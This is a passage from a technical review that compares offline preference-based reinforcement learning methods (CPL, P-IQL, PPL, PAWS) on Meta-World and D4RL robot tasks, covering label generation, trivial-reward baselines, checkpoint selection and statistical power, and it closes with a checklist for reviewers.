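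Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six tasks and with the same segment length as the CPL paper, but they made new recordings for their main results. They write that they use the CPL paper's recordings, but they do so only for a reproducibility check in an appendix. They also left out a step in the CPL code that cuts off each recording once the task has succeeded, so that finished attempts don't dominate the segments. Their *homogeneous* data come from policies that succeed about 50% of the time, and their *heterogeneous* data also include recordings from policies that succeed 20% of the time.

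Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten tasks, including all the earlier ones except bin picking. They adopted the CPL paper's changes to the simulator, but recorded equal amounts of data from four policies of different skill. They used 500 or 50 comparisons and never repeated a segment, so the policy learned from 1,000 or 100 segments. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, whereas the other two papers used three or four.

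### The results side by side

The table gives the average percentage success rate over each paper's tasks. In the CPL and PPL papers, the cloning baseline concentrates on preferred segments. The last column gives results for PPL or the simpler version of PAWS.

| Experiment | Cloning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL or PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL paper, states, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | – |
| CPL paper, states, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | – |
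| CPL paper, images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | – |
| CPL paper, images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 | – |
| PPL paper, homogeneous, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| PPL paper, homogeneous, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| PPL paper, heterogeneous, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| PPL paper, heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |
| PAWS paper, 500 comparisons | 57.3 | 70.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 |
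| PAWS paper, 50 comparisons | 46.2 | 48.9 | 42.9 | 50.8 |

Even within the CPL paper, CPL's lead is ten points with states and dense comparisons but only half a point with images and sparse comparisons. In the image experiments, CPL's shorter training time and smaller network are better reasons to use it than its lead. Hejna and colleagues suggest that P-IQL does better with images because training on randomly shifted copies of each image improves its value estimates.

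The largest reversal is in the PPL paper. On bin picking with dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL in the CPL paper, with a success rate of 80.0% against 70.6%. On the PPL paper's homogeneous data, CPL fell to 22.7% and P-IQL to 62.0%, while PPL reached 83.5%. On the heterogeneous data, CPL's success rate was 1.2%.

In the PAWS paper, P-IQL's small lead over CPL with 500 comparisons is mostly due to the choice of tasks. On the five tasks that all three papers share, P-IQL averaged 74.2% and CPL 73.6%. On the other five, P-IQL averaged 67.2% and CPL 61.6%. Preference Transformer averaged 73.5% over all ten tasks, a little more than P-IQL. With 50 comparisons, however, CPL trailed P-IQL by eight points even on the shared tasks.

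Results for DPPO disagree even more. It did well in An and colleagues' experiments but averaged only 14% with 500 comparisons in the PAWS paper. DPPO relies on a large set of unlabelled recordings, and the PAWS experiment had none. Taranovic and colleagues recognise this and leave DPPO out of their main tables.

### Rerunning CPL on its original data

Cho and colleagues ran the published CPL code on the published CPL data. The average success rate was 64% with dense comparisons and 62% with sparse ones, compared with 67% and 68% in the original paper. The rate for bin picking with dense comparisons was 76.0%, close to the original 80.0%. Plate sliding was the exception, at 45% instead of 61%.

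PPL averaged 65% and 63% on the same data, performing about as well as CPL, and did much better than CPL only on the new recordings. The rerun supports CPL's original scores, but it doesn't test CPL's lead over P-IQL because it leaves out P-IQL.

The rerun also shows how much results can vary by chance. With sparse comparisons, CPL's success rate at bin picking had a standard deviation of 21 points across four seeds, so a gap of a few points on one task is weak evidence of a real difference.

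Some datasets are simply easier than others. Pressing the button was hard in the CPL paper, where the recorded policy succeeded 16% of the time, and all the methods did much better on it in the PPL paper. Comparing each method with cloning on the same data partly corrects for this. These are the leads over cloning, in percentage points, for policies that learned from states:

| Method | CPL paper, dense | CPL paper, sparse | PPL paper, homogeneous dense | PPL paper, homogeneous sparse |
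|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | +5 | +12 | +4 | +13 |
| CPL | +15 | +17 | −7 | −4 |

P-IQL improves on cloning by almost the same amount in both papers, so their results differ mainly for CPL. The labels in the PPL paper must contain useful information, because P-IQL learned from them.

At least four changes could have hurt CPL: using new recordings, letting them continue after success, producing labels differently, and changing the network. Cho and colleagues used layers of 256 units instead of 512 and turned off *dropout*, which randomly disables units during training to reduce overfitting. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method. No experiment reverses these changes one at a time.

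The uncut recordings are a plausible cause. Once a drawer is open, the arm can hover beside it for the rest of the attempt, and many segments will show only hovering. CPL raises the probability of every action in a preferred segment, so it may learn much about what to do after success but little about how to succeed. Running CPL on cut and uncut versions of the same recordings would test this.

### How oracle programs produce the labels

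All three papers use labels intended to follow regret, but they calculate them differently. Hejna and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task until it succeeded every time. They then scored each segment with the formula for regret in a deterministic world, which needs only the segment's rewards and the values of its first and last states. They estimated those values by averaging the expert's Q-function over 64 actions sampled from the expert in each state. A Q-function can be badly wrong about states missing from its training data, and an expert rarely reaches the states that a mediocre policy does. The researchers therefore added recordings of mediocre policies to the expert's training data before training began.

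Hejna and colleagues also tried adding up the estimated advantage of each step, using the expert's log-probabilities, and running the expert forward from states in the segment. All these methods should in theory give the same labels, but they disagreed. The team chose the deterministic formula because it usually agreed best with the others. That is sensible, but agreement between estimates doesn't show that any of them is accurate.

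Cho and colleagues say in their main text that their labels may be noisier because they didn't retrain the expert's Q-function on the recordings. In an appendix, they say instead that the labelling method stayed the same and only the dataset changed. They don't report how many labels retraining would have changed. Label noise could plausibly explain the disagreement, but it would have to harm CPL much more than P-IQL, since both learned from the same labels.

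Other work confirms that labels alone can change a result substantially. *VLP* (2025) trained P-IQL to press the Meta-World button using labels from several vision-language models, and the success rate ranged from 41% to 90% depending on the model. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated labellers, found that methods that did well with reliable labels often did poorly when the labeller could make mistakes. Neither result compares CPL's sensitivity to labels with P-IQL's.

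*B-Pref* also found that perfect labels aren't always the most useful. On hard tasks such as controlling a four-legged robot, marking similar segments as equal or skipping them worked better. This matters for dense datasets, which rank every pair, however close. If all the segments come from one policy, many pairs will differ by less than the error in the oracle's estimate. Segments from policies of very different skill should be easier to rank correctly.

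Taranovic and colleagues took their labels from the log-probabilities of the best of their four policies, a method that Hejna and colleagues had tried and decided against. A quarter of the segments also came from this policy. It will tend to give high probabilities to its own actions, so the labels are partly biased towards its own segments. The best policy is not always an expert either, and succeeds only 80% of the time at pulling a lever.

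### Does CPL need more comparisons?

In the clearest test, Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments fixed and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except plate sliding. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward network no longer fitted the labels. On door opening, the network's final loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with 16. The researchers had tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings, so CPL's lead may have grown partly because P-IQL's reward network needed more training.

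Switching between the dense and sparse datasets is a less precise test, because the sparse data have far fewer labels but eight times as many segments. Hejna and colleagues emphasise that CPL's lead is larger with dense comparisons. But with state observations, CPL's average is nearly the same with dense comparisons (66.6%) and sparse ones (67.9%). Its lead is smaller on the sparse data because P-IQL improves by seven points when it has more segments to learn from. The PPL paper's homogeneous data show the same pattern, with CPL staying at 51% while P-IQL gains six points.

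The PAWS paper uses much smaller datasets, the larger of which has 500 comparisons, one-twentieth as many as the CPL paper's sparse dataset. Going from 500 comparisons to 50 reduced CPL's average by 25 points, P-IQL's by 22 and PAWS's by 27. Cloning doesn't use the comparisons, but it still lost 11 points because the number of segments also fell, from 1,000 to 100. Part of the decline is therefore due to having less recorded behaviour.

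With 50 comparisons, CPL and IPL both did worse than cloning on average, though IPL only slightly. CPL's result is consistent with its theory, which guarantees the right policy only with unlimited labels. The results also don't contradict the CPL paper, which never tested so few comparisons on Meta-World.

### Mixed skill and random noise

Cho and colleagues argue that CPL struggles with data from several policies because it ignores which policy produced each segment. Their comparison offers only limited support for this. When they moved from homogeneous to heterogeneous data with dense comparisons, CPL lost 17 points and P-IQL lost 10, but cloning lost 16. With sparse comparisons, CPL, P-IQL and cloning all lost about 11 points, while PPL lost about 6.

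The mixed data are also worse on average, since they include a policy with only 20% success. Isolating the effect of mixing would require a comparison with data from a single policy of the same average skill. Mixing can't explain why CPL does worse than cloning in the PPL paper, because CPL also does worse on the homogeneous data. In the PAWS paper, CPL beats cloning by ten points on a mixture of four policies.

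Taranovic and colleagues propose another explanation, the kind of mistakes in the recordings. The CPL and PPL papers both recorded partly trained policies and then added noise, so their data contain consistent mistakes as well as random ones. Taranovic and colleagues describe the data, not quite accurately, as expert behaviour with independent random noise added to each action. Both papers used the same amount of noise, so the noise can't explain why the two papers' results disagree.

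The distinction still helps explain the PAWS results. In the PAWS data, a quarter of the segments come from a policy that succeeds 95% of the time on average, so a learner can do well by copying those segments. The CPL paper's data contain no segments from such a policy. The recorded attempts succeed 44% of the time on average, so CPL has to combine good decisions from different attempts, or at least remove the noise, to reach 68% success.

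One of the CPL paper's baselines supports this reading. Hejna and colleagues cloned only the best 10% of attempts, ranked by the true reward, and averaged 48% success. Cloning preferred segments did slightly better, at 51%, although the 10% baseline's smaller amount of data may have contributed to the difference. Choosing the best whole attempts was evidently not enough on these recordings, so PAWS, which gives every action in a good segment the same weight, might have a smaller advantage there. This is a guess, because nobody has tested PAWS on the CPL paper's data.

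PPL's advantage over CPL also lacks an independent test. The PAWS paper includes a version of CPL that penalizes departures from a reference policy, and describes this version as related to PPL. The version averaged 67.3% with 500 comparisons, almost the same as plain CPL. But it doesn't use the probabilities of the policy that made each recording, which are central to PPL.

### Do oracle labels favour the method that shares their assumption?

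CPL assumes that preference labels follow regret, and Hejna and colleagues tested it on labels calculated from regret. P-IQL fits its reward model as if labels followed summed reward, which is false for these data. If people's labels differ from the calculated ones, CPL's lead over P-IQL might not carry over to human preferences.

Hejna and colleagues reply that regret labels should help P-IQL, because its reward network then learns an approximate advantage, which has the benefits Knox and colleagues described. Errors in a learned advantage can still do harm, so theory alone doesn't show which method regret labels help more overall.

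The PAWS experiment shows that other methods can outperform a method even when the labels match its assumption. The labels rank segments by the sum of a policy's log-probabilities, which is exactly how CPL scores a segment. Yet P-IQL, Preference Transformer and PAWS all have higher averages than CPL at both label budgets. Any help CPL gets from the match is smaller than the disadvantage of learning from so few labels.

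A direct test would label the same segments twice, once by regret and once by summed reward, and train every method on both sets. None of the three papers does this. Papers that use summed reward also tend to differ in other ways. For example, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels 25-step Meta-World segments by their summed true reward and counts a pair as a tie if the sums differ by 12.5 or less. It compares its method with IQL trained on an ordinary learned reward, and with Preference Transformer, DPPO and IPL, but not with CPL.

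IPL's results also differ between papers. Hejna and Sadigh found it roughly as good as learning a separate reward and then running IQL. In the PAWS paper, with 500 comparisons, it averaged 59.8%, 11 points below P-IQL. IPL assumes that preferences depend on summed reward, so the PAWS paper's regret labels may have put it at a disadvantage. But P-IQL's reward network makes the same assumption, and P-IQL still scored much higher.

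Labels calculated from the simulator's reward also reflect that reward's flaws, whichever formula is used. Cho and colleagues noticed that PPL earned the highest return on door opening but had a fairly low success rate, 39% with homogeneous dense data. They concluded that a policy can exploit the imprecise reward without opening the door. A method can therefore follow the oracle's preferences well and still have a low success rate, which is the measure the papers report.

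### What happens with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots. The recordings come from D4RL, a standard collection of data for offline learning. Scores are relative to an expert, who gets about 100:

| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
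| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL beats P-IQL on three of the four datasets, including a clear win on one hopping dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labeller's pre-planned rules explain CPL's poor result on the walking replay data, but they didn't collect new labels to check. The uneven quality of the recordings may also explain it. CPL trails Preference Transformer on both replay datasets, which vary widely in quality because they contain behaviour from a policy that was still learning.

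Here, CPL learned from labels that DPPO's preference predictor generated, not directly from the human labels. This gave CPL the dense comparisons that suit it, but its results also depend on how good the predictor was.

Taranovic and colleagues got quite different results on their own walking and hopping data with 500 oracle comparisons. On hopping, CPL's average return was 398, compared with 571 for P-IQL and 401 for cloning. On walking, CPL reached 446 and P-IQL 947. Here, CPL had no predictor to generate extra labels, and the recordings were different, so we can't tell whether human labels suit CPL better than oracle labels.

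For manipulation, the best human evidence is the PAWS paper's study of ten people. Each of them watched pairs of videos side by side and made 50 choices for button pressing and 50 for door opening, with no option to call a tie. Each training run used one person's labels. The table compares the resulting success rates with those from 50 oracle labels, in per cent:

| Method | Button, oracle | Button, people | Door, oracle | Door, people |
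|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 69 | 45 | 48 | 74 |
| P-IQL | 72 | 53 | 52 | 64 |
| CPL | 70 | 48 | 36 | 56 |
| Preference Transformer | 71 | 55 | 62 | 77 |
| PAWS, simple network | 82 | 56 | 65 | 86 |

Cloning doesn't use the preference labels, yet its success rate changed by about 25 points on each task between the two experiments. The recordings or some other condition must therefore have differed, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The results don't show that human labels are worse for buttons and better for doors.

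In every column, PAWS ranks first and CPL ranks below P-IQL. On door opening with human labels, P-IQL and CPL both did worse than cloning, so learning from the preferences hurt performance. The simple version of PAWS did significantly better than cloning, P-IQL, CPL and IPL on that task, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. On button pressing, its only significant advantage was over cloning, even under a less strict correction.

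The study provides no evidence that CPL does better with human labels than with oracle labels. But CPL was already behind with 50 oracle labels, and its best results on Meta-World used at least 10,000. Nobody has yet compared CPL and P-IQL on a manipulation dataset with that many human labels.

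## What does a fair comparison of baselines require?

A fair comparison requires a task on which the reward matters. On some widely used robot datasets, a policy trained with every reward set to zero does about as well as one trained on the true reward, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method learned anything from preferences. Researchers also have to match or disclose what each method receives, and run enough trials to tell the methods apart.

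### Tasks that need no reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked 17 datasets from D4RL. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and retrained the policy. They tested four offline algorithms and tabulated the scores for one of them, Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three training runs. Here are four of the datasets:

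| Dataset | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot, and the kitchen task has a robot arm move objects such as a kettle and a microwave door. On six of the 17 datasets, the average reward led to a higher score than the true reward. The maze was different because its recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so the policy needs the reward to learn which place to go to.

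The reason lies in how AWR works. It is a weighted form of behaviour cloning, in which each recorded action has the weight

exp((return that followed − estimated value of the state) / β)

where β controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, the return and the value are zero too, and every weight is exp(0) = 1. AWR is then ordinary behaviour cloning, which does well when the recordings are mostly good.

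A policy can learn even from a constant reward if attempts end early. Suppose a hopping robot earns 1 point per step, and an attempt ends when it falls. From the same state, one recorded attempt lasts 100 more steps and another lasts 20. If the estimated value is 60 and β = 40, actions in the longer attempt get a weight of 2.7 and those in the shorter one get 0.37. The policy learns to stay upright, although every step earned the same reward. Shin and colleagues describe this as information leaking from the terminal state. In a deterministic task, the leak disappears if all attempts have the same length.

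A learned reward should therefore beat these trivial rewards. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, Shin and colleagues' best method reached 100 on the half-cheetah replay data, but the constant reward would score 95. On the medium maze, the same method reached 86 with 15 comparisons, while the constant reward would score −16. Of the two results, only the maze result is good evidence that the comparisons helped.

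How large the gap must be before a dataset counts as suitable is less clear. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier workshop version, divides the loss of performance by the true-reward score and sets the threshold at 25%. The 2023 version divides by the range between the true-reward score and the worst alternative, and sets the threshold at 20%. For a half-cheetah dataset recorded from a random policy, the loss was 539% under the old formula and 20% under the new one. Both versions selected the same five datasets from the same scores. One was the kitchen dataset in the table, where the rounded scores for the true reward and zero reward are equal. Researchers should fix the formula and threshold before they see the scores.

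### Testing wrong rewards on Meta-World

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a stricter check on eight Meta-World tasks. Their recordings came from policies that were still learning, up to the point where they succeeded roughly half the time. They trained IQL on these recordings with the true reward and three wrong ones:

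| Reward | Average success | Drawer opening |
|---|---|---|
| True | 86% | 100% |
| Zero | 10% | 26% |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 9% | 22% |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 0.3% | 0% |

The reversed reward is a useful test because it favours the opposite of the task. If a policy trained with it still succeeds, its behaviour comes from the recordings. Choi and colleagues chose these tests because Li, Misra and colleagues had found, in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that policies trained on popular datasets can do well with all three wrong rewards. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that don't appear in the data, so they learn to stay close to recorded behaviour for as long as possible. If the recordings mostly show a robot staying upright, the policy keeps it upright whatever the reward.

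Choi and colleagues' datasets clearly pass this test, but that doesn't make every comparison on them informative. Their method, LiRE, sorts clips into ranked lists and learns a reward from all the pairs that the lists imply. These are success rates with 500 comparisons:

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Ordinary learned reward | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 26% | 98% | 99% |
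| Closing a box | 93% | 1% | 10% | 52% |
| Pressing a button from above | 88% | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 79% | 25% | 25% | 49% |

Drawer opening shows that preferences help, but the task is too easy to show a difference between the two methods. On the last two tasks, the ordinary learned reward did no better than zero reward. Without the zero-reward column, a reader might mistake the learned reward's 25% success rate at sweeping for a modest benefit from the labels.

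### Different tasks with the same name

A benchmark's name doesn't fully identify the task. McLean and colleagues built Meta-World+ because Meta-World had gone through many undocumented changes, which made published results hard to compare. The reward functions differ between Meta-World's first and second versions, so a program that labels preferences by summed reward could label the same pair of clips differently under each. Meta-World+ lets researchers reproduce results from the earlier versions.

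The CPL and PAWS papers change the goal and starting position, and also remove the readings from the previous step. For walking and running, Taranovic and colleagues also made every attempt last exactly 250 steps, whereas some of the standard tasks end when the robot falls. This removes the leak from early endings, but it also means their hopping scores can't be compared with CPL's scores on the D4RL hopping data.

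### Scoring the preference separately from the task

Success rates on Meta-World don't measure whether a robot opened a drawer gently. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that measures both the task and the preference. It extends LIBERO, a simulated suite of manipulation tasks, and covers 37 preferences of three kinds:

- **Motion preferences** concern the path, such as keeping away from a certain object.
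- **Skill preferences** concern how the robot does something, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- **User profiles** affect which object or place the robot chooses, such as a coaster for someone who wants to protect the table.

Each attempt gets a satisfaction label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the overall satisfaction score is

satisfaction = average over attempts of (1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) × d

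A robot that handles the mug carefully but fails to move it therefore gets no credit. Without any training on preferences, the VLA π0.5 completed every task that came with a skill preference, but its satisfaction score was only 25%. The success rate alone would not have shown that it largely failed to follow the preferences.

Comparing the two scores also helps separate failures at the task from failures to follow the preference. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, π0.5 averaged 85% success and 82% satisfaction in familiar layouts, and 37% and 28% in new ones. Dividing satisfaction by success gives an average label for successful attempts of 0.97 in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. Most of the drop in satisfaction therefore comes from failing the task, though the policy also follows the preference less well when it succeeds.

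The benchmark can't yet rank CPL against P-IQL, because its policies learn from demonstrations and written preferences instead of pairwise comparisons. However, it includes demonstrations of the same tasks with and without a preference, which researchers could turn into comparisons. The benchmark also measures satisfaction automatically, using thresholds that its developers set partly by inspection, so a study of real users would still need people to judge the results.

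### Matching what each method receives

The largest difference in inputs is usually that some methods collect new experience. In the CPL paper, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm, collected 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator. Including the original recordings, it had 25 times as much data as CPL in the dense experiment and four times as much in the sparse one. The paper discloses this and reports PPO's results separately from those of the other methods. PPO still didn't consistently beat CPL. This favours CPL, but PPO was sensitive to its settings, so the result doesn't show that new experience is worthless.

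Unlabelled recordings can matter as much. The PAWS experiment had none for DPPO to use, and with 500 comparisons DPPO succeeded at sweeping 9% of the time and at peg insertion 1% of the time. Missing data may not fully explain these scores, because DPPO averaged only 15% on the eight replay tasks in Choi and colleagues' experiments, where offline recordings were available beyond the labelled clips. It did much better at closing a box on a different dataset, with 41% against LiRE's 25%.

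Two methods that each use 500 comparisons can produce very different datasets. If researchers use every clip once, 500 comparisons cover 1,000 clips and produce 500 training pairs. LiRE places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Its 500 comparisons covered about 237 clips and produced about 5,700 training pairs. LiRE infers the extra pairs from the ranking, which assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A paper should report the numbers of questions asked, clips shown and pairs used in training.

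The same calculation makes CPL's dense dataset look less impractical. Its 3.1 million pairs are far too many for people to label, but sorting its 2,500 clips with LiRE's procedure would take only about 25,000 comparisons, or 21 to 35 hours at three to five seconds each. That is still two and a half times as many comparisons as in the sparse dataset, and the work of building one ranked list is hard to divide among several people because each question depends on earlier answers.

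Pretraining can distort a comparison in two ways. First, a robot model that already does the task well will have a high success rate whatever it learns from preferences, so researchers should report the starting checkpoint's score. Second, some versions may be trained on extra data. Li and colleagues found that mixing ordinary LIBERO data into preference training raised success from 44% to 73% when the preference was implied by context, but the preference-only version lacked that data. They also made a fairer comparison, with a version trained on the same two datasets one after the other. The gap there was much smaller, with 70% satisfaction for mixed training and 68% for sequential training.

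#### Networks and tuning

Researchers should use the same policy network for every method unless the network is part of the method. They also need to check what each setting means in the code. The PAWS paper lists a temperature of 0.3333 for P-IQL and 3.0 for Preference Transformer. These values are probably equivalent, because some programs divide the advantage by the temperature and others multiply by it. Copying either value into the other program would make the exponent nine times too small.

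Tuning is harder to equalise. Taranovic and colleagues used each baseline's recommended settings, which avoids deliberately neglecting the baselines, but those settings came from larger datasets. In contrast, the 10% effective sample size for PAWS matches the best value in a test on three of the benchmark's own tasks. If that test guided the choice, PAWS received some tuning on the test tasks that the baselines did not.

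Choi and colleagues' results show how much training length can affect a comparison. In their main experiment, they trained the reward networks for both LiRE and the ordinary learned reward for 300 passes through the data. Average success over the eight tasks was 75% with LiRE and 40% with the ordinary learned reward. With 5,000 passes, the averages were about 81% and 57%. LiRE was still clearly better, but its lead fell from 34 points to 24. A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for every method and choose each method's settings on tasks that don't count towards the final result.

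### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | It did more than copy the data |
| Cloning preferred segments | It got more from the labels than a simple filter would |
| Cloning the truly best attempts | It did better than copying the best whole attempts in the data |
| Zero or constant reward | Its learned scores helped, beyond the algorithm's caution and any clues from attempt length |
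| Reward learning and then reinforcement learning on the same labels | Its way of using the labels was better on these data |

Cloning only the preferred segments discards half the data, so a poor result may come from the smaller dataset. The CPL paper reduces this problem by first cloning all the segments and then continuing with the preferred ones. Cloning the best attempts requires the true reward to choose them, which a real preference learner wouldn't have. The result also depends on how many attempts the researchers keep. If all attempts have the same length, cloning all recordings also serves as the zero-reward test for AWR and IQL.

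Reinforcement learning with the true reward shows roughly how well a policy could do if the labels were perfect. Preference-based methods sometimes exceed this baseline, though people often treat it as a ceiling. Choi and colleagues' policies pressed a button behind a wall 79% of the time when trained with LiRE's reward and 56% with the true one. A learned reward can give more useful guidance at each step than a hand-written one, even if it describes the task less accurately.

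If a policy scores low even when trained on the true reward, the learning algorithm may be the problem. In Shin and colleagues' tests, AWR with the true reward scored 4,096 on half-cheetah data from a partly trained policy, but only 468 on data from an expert. Better preference labels probably wouldn't fix that low score. The main PAWS comparison has no policy trained on the true reward, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from the labels and how many from having only 1,000 segments.

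### Choosing the checkpoint

A policy's measured success rate varies during training, partly because the policy changes and partly by chance. Reporting only the best checkpoint's score favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 50% at each of 20 checkpoints, and researchers test each checkpoint with 25 rollouts, or trial attempts. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 10 percentage points, so the best of the 20 scores will average about 69% even though the true rate stays at 50%.

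The CPL and PAWS papers reduce this problem by averaging over eight neighbouring checkpoints, with 25 rollouts each, before taking the highest value. With 200 rollouts, the standard error at 50% success is 3.5 points. A run with 100 checkpoints has 12 separate windows of eight, and if the true success rate were 50% throughout, the best window would average about 56%. That six-point inflation is small compared with some of the gaps between methods, but larger than CPL's half-point lead over P-IQL in one image experiment.

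Scores also depend on whether researchers choose the best checkpoint before or after averaging across seeds. If one seed scores 60% and then 40%, and another scores 40% and then 60%, choosing the best checkpoint for each seed gives an average of 60%. Averaging the seeds first gives 50% at both checkpoints. Every method should also have a similar number of checkpoints, since each one is another chance at a high score. The PAWS experiments evaluated the baselines every 5,000 training steps and PAWS every 250, so the number of chances each method got depended on how long it trained.

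Choosing a checkpoint this way isn't fully offline. Testing 100 checkpoints with 25 rollouts each takes 2,500 attempts per seed, as many as in the original CPL recordings, and these are much easier to run in a simulator than on a physical robot.

Choi and colleagues average the last five checkpoints, with 50 rollouts each, over six seeds, instead of selecting the best checkpoint. This choice can change how methods rank. On a sweeping task, LiRE averaged 78% and Shin and colleagues' method 94%, but Choi and colleagues note that LiRE's best checkpoint was competitive. Researchers who choose the best checkpoint should run new rollouts with it and report only those.

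### Seeds, rollouts and intervals

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. Different seeds produce different policies, while different rollouts test the same policy again. Extra rollouts therefore can't show how much the training method varies. If every seed has the same number of rollouts, then

variance of the average = seed variance / S + p(1 − p) / (S × n)

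where S is the number of seeds, n is the number of rollouts per seed and p is the success rate. Suppose p is 50% and the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds:

| Design | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seeds, 25 rollouts each | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 4 seeds, 200 rollouts each | 800 | 7.7 points |
| 10 seeds, 25 rollouts each | 250 | 5.7 points |

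Adding six seeds helps more here than adding 700 rollouts. A variation of 15 points is realistic, since CPL's success rate at bin picking varied by 21 points in the rerun of its original data.

Error bars are easy to misread because they can measure different sources of variation. Li and colleagues report standard deviations over ten evaluations of fixed checkpoints, and say that these don't include variation between training runs. In the PAWS study with human labels, each of the ten seeds used a different person's labels, so the error bars combine differences between people with differences between training runs. This is useful for predicting results with a new person, but it doesn't separate the two causes.

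With only three seeds, the choice of average can change which method scores higher. Shin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which clips to show people in the kitchen task. On a scale where the true reward scores 100, choosing pairs by expected information gain had a mean score of 159, and choosing pairs on which the reward networks disagreed had a mean of 105. The order reversed under the interquartile mean, which gives less weight to extreme results and which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning. Information gain then scored 103 and disagreement 139, which suggests that three seeds were too few to rank the two methods.

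#### Trials on a physical robot

Small numbers of rollouts are a bigger problem on physical robots. Suppose one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20. The observed difference is 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.152

An approximate 95% interval for the difference (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −10 to +50 points, so the first policy might be much better or slightly worse. If the true success rates were 70% and 50%, researchers would need about 90 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With true rates of 70% and 65%, they would need about 1,400 trials per policy.

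Using the same starting positions for both policies can help, because some positions are harder than others. But 20 trials are still too few to tell these policies apart. In the most favourable case, the second policy never succeeds from a position where the first fails, and there are four positions where only the first succeeds. Even then, if the policies were equally good, all four positions would favour the same policy one time in eight.

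Researchers can prevent other errors without running more trials. They should define success in advance, alternate between the policies so that changes in lighting or wear affect both, and have someone score the videos without knowing which policy produced them. They should also describe how each policy fails, because one that usually stops just short of opening the drawer is different from one that hits the table, even if both succeed half the time.

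### A short protocol for reviewers

1. Look for a zero- or constant-reward result on the same data. If it is close to the true-reward result, don't count the experiment as evidence about preference learning.
2. Check the benchmark version, any changes to the task, the attempt length and the rule for ending an attempt.
3. For each method, list the questions asked, the clips shown, the unlabelled recordings, the new environment steps and the pretraining data. Ask for an additional run if an unexplained difference favours the new method.
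4. Check that the baselines include cloning, reward learning on the same labels, and training on the true reward. Compare how many settings the researchers tried for each.
5. Find out how they chose the checkpoint. Ask for the final checkpoints or new rollouts if they report the best score.
6. Count seeds and rollouts separately, and look for an interval around the *difference* between methods.
7. If the preference concerns how the robot does the task, ask for separate scores for success and preference satisfaction.

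### When equal inputs are unfair

Giving every method the same inputs can put a method at a disadvantage by removing something it was designed to use, such as unlabelled recordings for DPPO or new attempts for an online method. Equal inputs are right for finding out which algorithm learns most from a particular dataset, but a team deciding how to train its robot may learn more from comparing total costs.

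Whether extra training steps are practical depends heavily on the setting. PPO's 3.84 million extra steps are practical in a simulator. On a physical arm, they would take 53 hours of movement at 20 actions per second, or 44 days at one action per second. With 250 steps per attempt, a person or a machine would also have to reset the scene more than 15,000 times.

Suppose two methods reach the same success rate, but one needs 10,000 comparisons and no robot time, while the other needs 500 comparisons and ten hours of supervised practice. At four seconds per comparison, labelling takes 11.1 hours for the first method and about 0.6 hours for the second. The second is cheaper if an hour of supervised practice costs less than about 1.06 hours of labelling. A lab with an idle robot and a lab that rents one could reasonably choose different methods. Researchers should therefore report labelling time,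 robot time and computing time separately, and include the time they spent on tuning.
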